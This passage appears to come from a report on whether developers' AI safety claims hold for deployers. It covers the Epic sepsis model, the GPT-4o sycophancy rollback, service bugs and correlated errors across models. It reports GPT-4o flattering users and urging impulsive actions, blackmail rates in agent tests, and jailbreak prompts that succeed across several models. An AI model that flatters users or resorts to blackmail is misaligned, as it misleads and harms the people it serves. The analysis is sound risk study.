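*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of the original paper's points but objects to blanket statements. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that working out which takes care. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the original paper's title suggests, and is mostly about how far a model's good behaviour carries over to situations its developer did not foresee.

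Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can apply much of what it learns in training to quite different situations. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The model never faced the dilemma itself, and none of the conversations involved tools. Its misbehaviour on the agent tests still fell to about zero, with roughly a twenty-eighth of the data that a more direct method had needed. The training also improved the model's results on a broader audit, which the more direct method did not. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of this material was about blackmail.

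So a disposition such as reluctance to blackmail can be at least partly a property of the model. Both sides of the debate can accept this, because a model has all the information it needs to recognise blackmail, whereas in the phishing example that information is missing. The study is limited evidence, since Anthropic tested its own models in a handful of fictional situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero does not guarantee safety in every situation.

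In one study, Claude 4's chat-based safety training did not carry over to agents, but later training on ethical advice did, even though it also used only chat. A deployer reading a system card would have trouble telling which kind of training led to a good score.

### Which claims carry over

A deployer can still sort a developer's claims by how much to trust them. The table applies when the deployer uses the model version that the developer tested.

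| The developer's claim | Does it carry over? | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses material that is harmful in any setting | Fairly well | Fine-tuning, or a host without the developer's filters |
| The model is far safer than another one | Usually | Little, if the gap is very large |
| The model is slightly safer than another one | No | Almost any change |
| A stated percentage of its answers are unsafe | No | Documents, instructions, a different mix of users |
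| It behaves well as an agent | Partly | New tools, a new name, a test it recognised |
| A guardrail catches most violations | No | An industry with its own rules |
| It will not help with fraud | No | Facts about the user that only the deployer has |

The second and third rows rest mainly on the Bloomberg retrieval study. The models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them, and An and colleagues conclude that a buyer who picks the safest model in ordinary tests will probably have the safest one for retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead of Zephyr-Beta in both settings. Among models with similar scores, though, the order changed. Gemma-7B rose from sixth place to second, partly because it was so poor at using documents that it also refused 22.2 per cent of harmless questions. A deployer that measured only unsafe answers would have missed those refusals.

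A failure in a developer's tests is more likely to carry over to a deployer's system than a pass is. Many of the questions that got unsafe answers without documents also got them with documents, and adding the documents caused new failures. Deployers should therefore take a reported failure seriously in any configuration, but check a reported pass in their own. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to make false statements more often than recent models do. The bank should assume that its assistant has the same fault until a test with the vendor's system prompt gives it reason to think otherwise.

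## Failures of models that many organisations shared

A shared model can fail the organisations that deploy it in three ways. The developer's claim may never have been true for one deployer's patients or customers. The claim may have been true until someone changed the model or its settings, or until the people the model served changed. Or the model itself may be no worse, but a fault in the service that runs it degrades its output. A test before adoption can expose a claim that was never true for the deployer, but it can't detect a later change or fault.

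The best-documented example of a claim that failed locally involves a sepsis prediction model that hospitals bought to use as an alarm. The model is far simpler than a foundation model and much easier to test, but hundreds of hospitals were using it before the first independent test appeared.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic added a model to its record system that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert if the estimate passes a threshold that the hospital sets. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. By 2021, Fierce Healthcare reports, the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals.

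A hospital that switched the model on without testing it was relying on the accuracy reported in Epic's documents, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations,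 and only 12 per cent of those alerts were right, or roughly 6,100 false alarms for about 840 cases caught.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for identifying patients whom doctors have already identified. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

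A later study tested this explanation more directly by using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. On that data, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases and could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

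Epic's other, stronger argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Jercich quotes this estimate in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Those patients were 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find each one. Whether a hospital thinks this worthwhile might depend on how many nurses it has.

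Any customer could have run a similar test. Epic says that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and every hospital had records of its own patients. The test could have used far fewer than 38,500 hospitalisations. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, so running the model with alerts hidden from staff would have yielded 100 cases in under two weeks. By a standard formula, 100 cases would give an AUC accurate to within about 0.06, which is enough to tell 0.63 from 0.76. A hospital with one case a day would have needed a little over three months. Deciding which patients really had sepsis is harder, since Epic and Michigan disagreed about this.

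Still, the Michigan paper came out about three years after the model's release. Some hospitals may have tested the model earlier without publishing their results, but unpublished results would not have helped the others.

Later studies found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for the reasons, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's figures were therefore about right for some hospitals, while in others the model performed worse than chance. A hospital could not have inferred from the number of other buyers how well the model would work for its own patients.

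### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can train it further on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, after each had trained its copy on local data.

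| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of the cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its claim held up well. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the newer version at every site.

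A hospital can't choose an alarm threshold from the AUC alone, even if the AUC is accurate. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of cases, whereas Emory needed 37. If the two had swapped thresholds, Michigan would have missed many more patients and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases at that threshold, not 60 per cent.

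The results could also be slightly too favourable. A case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues think this mattered little, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. In the basic theory of cascades, credible bad news should make many adopters reconsider. Some of these organisations may have done so and found that the old model worked for them, as it did at some sites. Others may have kept it because the new one takes more effort to set up, or out of inattention.

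Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, was more careful. Before considering the second version of the sepsis model for clinical use, it ran the model for more than five months in 2024, on 198,494 encounters, without sending alerts to nurses (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the hospital had used to train the model, 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally. At one threshold the model caught 82 per cent of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each real case.

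### When the patients or the model change

A silent trial tests a model only on the patients in the hospital at the time. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause, meaning the model performed worse because the mix of patients had changed. It also notes that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. The alerts became unusable without Epic having to change anything, and no test in 2019 would have predicted this.

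The developer of a hosted foundation model can also change the model itself. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. In under a year, OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without changing its name. Most users presumably expected the new version to behave much like the previous one.

One version of ChatGPT flattered its users. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

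The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had also run safety checks, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on its numbers over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

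OpenAI initially suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery and weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The A/B tests had a similar weakness because they also relied on what users liked.

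The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, though not all of them would have used it during those five days.

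It is less clear whether the update reached businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT. These businesses usually access the models through an application programming interface (API), where their software requests a model by name. Early in 2025 the name "gpt-4o" pointed to a fixed version from August 2024, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. If that was still true in late April, products using that name would not have changed.

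Another API model name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to whatever model ChatGPT was using. Willison (2025) records that an update in March reached the API this way. The Decoder, reporting on the April reversal, wrote that the name still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, so the flattering version might have reached customers who used it. But Neowin (2025) reported at launch that the update was only in ChatGPT and not yet available through the API. OpenAI may have withdrawn it before it reached the API. There is no good evidence that the update affected businesses' own products, although firms whose staff used ChatGPT directly may well have encountered it.

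OpenAI still offers a model name that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company introduced this name, "chat-latest", in May 2026 and changed the model behind it in June, August and October. Each time, it advised customers to use other models for their products. A deployer that ignored this advice could have tested its system in May and been running a different model by the end of June.

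Developers sometimes catch such problems before many people complain. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, within a week of deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI sees traffic from all its users, so it can notice an increase too small for any single customer to find.

### Faults in the service

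A model can also give worse answers when nobody has decided to change it. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's output worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, and engineers who discussed the episode said this was hard to do consistently. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes of the reported problems by 12 September and found that same day that one of the bugs also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September.

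A deployer's own tests could easily miss an intermittent fault. If a fault spoils one answer in 100 and a firm checks 50 prompts a day, the firm has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one spoiled answer on any given day. A firm that sees one will probably attribute it to chance, since language models occasionally give bad answers anyway.

In 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and this time explained the causes in detail. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

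| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work, because of a bug |
| New system prompt asking for shorter text | 16 April | 20 April | A 3 per cent drop on one coding evaluation |

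Anthropic made the first change deliberately and announced it inside the product. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster. Users disagreed with this trade-off, but most kept the new default. A firm that had evaluated Claude Code in February would therefore have been relying on results for a setting many of its programmers no longer used.

The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions, then made the problem hard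 to reproduce. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a few lines of instructions, including a 25-word limit on text between the model's actions. Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3 per cent drop only when it removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations. Vendors write and revise system prompts all the time, usually with far less testing.

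Users noticed these problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Because the changes started at different times and affected different groups of users, they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says the reports and reproducible examples people sent in made the fixes possible.

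It doesn't give the number of organisations affected. Fortune (2026) describes the tool as popular with companies' engineering teams and individual programmers. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so some firms may have passed the problems on to their own customers. The API was unaffected, so in late March two firms that both said they used Opus 4.6 could have had quite different experiences, depending on which Anthropic software they used to access the model.

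OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how its API passed images to the models, which had made both worse at understanding pictures. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A firm that tested the models on launch day might have rejected them because of the bug.

### What a test before adoption would have caught

These cases differ in who noticed the problem and how long that took. In the table, "service fault" means the system did not run as its maker intended, and "change" covers both deliberate updates and shifts in the population a model serves.

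| Case | Type of failure | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Would a local test before adoption have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan | Claim never true locally | Researchers at a customer | About three years from release to publication | Yes |
| Sepsis alerts during Covid-19 | Change in patients | Nurses | Up to four weeks | No |
| GPT-4o update | Change in the model | Users and OpenAI | About five days | No |
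| Claude, August and September 2025 | Service fault | Users | Several weeks | No |
| Claude Code's effort setting and prompt | Change in settings | Users | 34 days and 4 days | No |
| Claude Code's memory bug | Service fault | Users | 15 days | No |
| GPT-6 image bug | Service fault | Not stated | Three days at most | Perhaps, but the fix made the result out of date |

A local test would have been most valuable for the sepsis model, whose failure also took longest to come to light, probably because its errors were hard to notice. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to anyone who read it, and millions of people could compare notes. When the sepsis model missed a case, no alert appeared, and the patient's later decline looked like many others on the ward. Somebody had to count the missed cases to see that there were too many. A bank whose assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee would have a similar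 problem, because most customers would believe it.

The GPT-4o update was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes many users' systems fail at the same time. Sharing one model exposed more users to the fault, but it also let OpenAI fix it for everyone in about a day by restoring the old version. Epic's customers, by contrast, each had to replace their own copy of the sepsis model, and many had not done so four years later.

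Staying on a fixed version protects a deployer against changes like the GPT-4o update. It would not have helped with the infrastructure bugs of 2025, which affected the systems around the model. It also cannot keep a model available if the provider suspends it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

A deployer has to keep testing after adoption to catch changes and service faults, and small declines take many test tasks to detect. Suppose a firm's coding agent normally completes 80 per cent of its test tasks, and a new system prompt lowers this to 77 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance, the firm would need about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. Using the same tasks both times would reduce the number, but few deployers have even several hundred.

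A test of any size can miss some faults if it does not resemble real use. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, such as when a programmer took a lunch break, so a firm could have run thousands of tasks without a long pause and never triggered it. Logs of real sessions and an easy way for staff to report problems would probably have been more useful here than a larger benchmark.

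A test before adoption still helps with monitoring because it gives the deployer a baseline. Without one, a firm that heard complaints in March 2026 could not have told whether Claude Code had become worse or the firm's programmers had started giving it harder work. A firm that did detect the decline could have moved urgent work to another developer's model. That would have avoided a fault in Anthropic's software, but switching would help less with a problem like flattery if the second model also tended to flatter users.

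## How often different models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful backup only if it tends to be right when the first is wrong. Correlated error is the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same inputs, often in the same way. It greatly affects how many firms fail together, though not how often any one firm's system fails.

### Ten deployers and one fault

Suppose ten deployers each face a 1 per cent chance of a given failure this year. The expected number of failures is 0.1, whether or not they share a model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten deployers fail is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10²⁰. If the only possible cause is a fault in a model they all use, that chance is 1 in 100.

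Most real cases fall in between. Suppose nine-tenths of each firm's risk comes from its own prompts, documents and staff, and a tenth from the shared model. The chance that all ten fail is still about 1 in 1,000, so even a small shared risk accounts for almost all the danger of a joint failure.

A single deployer has little reason to care whether its model makes the same mistakes as its competitors' models, because its own risk is 1 per cent in every case. It might even prefer to fail alongside its competitors, since its customers would have nowhere better to go and its managers could say they had made the same choice as everyone else.

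Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of making a claim in any year because its AI model fails. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and hardly ever more than 25. If the failures have a common cause and all happen together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about forty times as much money in reserve. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, said insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from an AI provider's failure. Regulators have a similar concern about banks, because customers cannot turn to another bank if every bank's systems fail at once.

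### How a better shared model can make firms worse off

Sharing a model can also lower the average quality of decisions, even if nothing goes wrong and the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The recruiters' mistakes are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list.

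Suppose there are three candidates and only the best is worth hiring. The Mallows model, a standard way to represent imperfect rankings, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. Suppose each misordered pair divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a recruiter and by 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60.2 per cent. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate.

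| | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 per cent chance of hiring the best candidate, down from 44.2 per cent when both used recruiters. The chance falls because, when the shared list is wrong and the first firm hires the wrong person, the second firm has to choose from the same faulty list instead of getting a fresh opinion from a recruiter.

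The loss in this example is small, as it is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. Two firms lose about 4 per cent in one of them, and three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552 in another. Under some other ranking models there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

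The result also depends on firms competing for the same people. It could apply to banks that use the same model to find good borrowers, but not to banks whose assistants answer questions about fees. For those banks, the main danger of sharing a model is that they could all fail together.

### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the effect on individuals. They use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every organisation they deal with, and measure it as

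H = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates.

If two lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants, independent errors would leave 1 per cent rejected by both. If the actual figure is 4 per cent, H, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected one, is 4. A value of 1 means joint failures are no more common than chance would produce. For the ten deployers with a single common fault, H would be 10¹⁸, so it is hard to use H to compare groups of different sizes.

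Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of small models on data such as US census records. The models in a set generally failed together more often when they all learned from the same records than when each had a separate sample from the same source. Their error rates were nearly identical in the two cases, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way different models can make the same mistakes. If *k* models learn from separate samples and each has probability *q* of being wrong about a certain person, all of them are wrong with probability *q*ᵏ. But if that person belongs to a rare group and the models share one sample that contains nobody from the group, they may all fail together. Training more models on the same sample won't fix this.

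Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects in the 2022 experiments. In image tasks, models built on a shared foundation model had fewer joint failures, relative to chance, than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the foundation model for each task also led to fewer of these failures than leaving its weights unchanged and training a simple classifier on top. Deployers that customise a model only through its system prompt also leave the weights unchanged, so their failures may be more alike than those of firms that fine-tune. This is a guess, because the experiments used much older models and no prompts.

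Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also doubt that separate decision-makers would make independent errors, because human recruiters share biases too. Their point about jobs is good, but it doesn't extend to most safety failures, because no other patient benefits if every hospital's model misses the same patient's sepsis.

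### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
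| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ratings. The models' errors were again strongly correlated.

Models from the same developer shared more errors, but on Helm, accuracy mattered much more. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers there 2.2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5. Models of similar size also shared more errors.

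A deployer that chooses the two best models from different developers, so that one can back up the other, may find that their errors are unusually similar. Even models with no known link can make nearly all the same errors. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

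Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all firms used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interviews, however many firms there were. If 20 firms each chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get none (0.75²⁰). When the 20 firms used different language models, the figure was around 20 per cent. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but much less than independent choices would have. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

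In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. These models had more correlated errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Successful applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred when all firms used the same model, because those who received offers tended to receive several.

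### Shared faults or hard questions

Two models can both get a question wrong because it is hard, even if they have no fault in common. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and every model gets them right. On the other half, each model is wrong 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each model is then wrong on 20 per cent of the whole test, so multiplying the error rates predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. The true figure is 8 per cent.

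Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). The original study, which Garg also worked on, had assumed that all wrong answers to a question were equally appealing. When the new analysis allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each answer, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

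But correcting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity. Researchers can't observe difficulty directly, so they infer it from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that fall in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models appeared independent of one another when analysed alone, and similar only when analysed alongside other companies' models. The Hugging Face models, which are more varied, formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than what they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face but cannot tell whether there is on Helm. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

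When different models make the same mistake, the cause makes little difference to how much an insurer pays. If ten banks' assistants misquote a fee, customers lose the same amount whether the models learned from the same data or the fee schedules were all confusing. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because rewriting a confusing fee schedule would probably help more than buying another model.

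### Whether people catch the errors

A human reviewer could be a better backup than a second model, unless the reviewer makes the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied this using 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the models' similarity, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

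Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro found no significant sign that the models had influenced the forecasts. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. A call-centre employee checking an answer about an unfamiliar product might defer more.

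People may also make the same errors as models without having consulted one. Before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users were already too confident on some topics and too doubtful on others, in a pattern that resembled the models'. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the later data.

### Shared safety failures

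There is less research on whether models share safety failures than on whether they share factual errors, and most of it uses prompts designed to defeat safety training. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), all three models tested gave unsafe answers to 200 of 480 such prompts, or 41.7 per cent. Whether this shows a shared weakness depends on how often each model failed. If each had failed independently on three-quarters of the prompts, all three would have failed together on about 42 per cent.

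*Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared the kinds of prompt that succeeded against five models. Of the kinds that worked on at least one model in a pair, 48 to 69 per cent worked on both, depending on the pair. The pair with the most overlap came from different developers, Meta and Mistral. The three Anthropic models overlapped less with one another, at 48 to 55 per cent. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that many models were weak in the same categories of harm, but it compared only five categories and treats the result as exploratory.

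These studies suggest that buying a model from a different developer does not reliably avoid a safety weakness, though they can't show how often ordinary customers would encounter one. Shared weaknesses matter more when someone is looking for them, because a fraudster who finds a prompt that works on one bank's assistant can quickly try it on other banks' assistants.

### What a second vendor is worth

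A second vendor protects well against an outage or a bad update at one developer, but only partly against wrong answers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) states that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider ready to take over. But *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that having several vendors does not spread the risk from a foundation model they all use. A deployer therefore needs to ask each vendor which model its product runs on.

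How much a firm can reduce wrong answers by combining AI systems depends heavily on which systems it combines. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to the same specification, using models from several developers. They ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If failures had been independent, that average would have fallen below one.

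Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs behind that average, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a typical single program. Many of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A bank's product terms, if difficult or ambiguous, could likewise lead two otherwise different models to make the same mistakes.

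A firm can't tell from the developers' names which models will work well together. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Adding more models doesn't reliably help either. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

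A deployer can estimate the value of a second model by giving both models the same test questions. Suppose the invented bank tries 1,000 questions and gets these results.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 910 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 20 |

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, divide shared error into two parts that the bank can calculate. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, which here is 20 out of 90 cases, or 22 per cent. The second is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If their answers match in 15 of those 20 cases, this is 75 per cent.

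If the bank compares the two models' answers and staff correctly resolve every disagreement, it will catch 35 of the first model's 50 errors. Undetected errors would fall from 5 per cent of questions to 1.5 per cent. If the models failed independently, with the same 75 per cent match rate, the figure would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Staff would have to review 75 questions in every 1,000.

With only fifty errors to go on, the comparison could plausibly catch anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent of the first model's errors. A test of this size would probably include only one example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 questions. The bank would learn more by adding questions that have caused complaints or confused its staff, and reporting those results separately because they would overstate the everyday error rate.

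## Who pays when a deployer relied on an untested claim

Even with a second model and staff to settle every disagreement between the two, the hypothetical bank would still answer about 15 in every 1,000 questions wrongly. If a wrong answer costs a customer money, the larger the share of the loss the bank has to bear, the more it should be willing to spend on testing. Developers' contracts leave nearly all of the loss with deployers. Regulators and courts have also held deployers responsible for systems they bought, though one large American case could make vendors responsible too.

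### What developers promise their business customers

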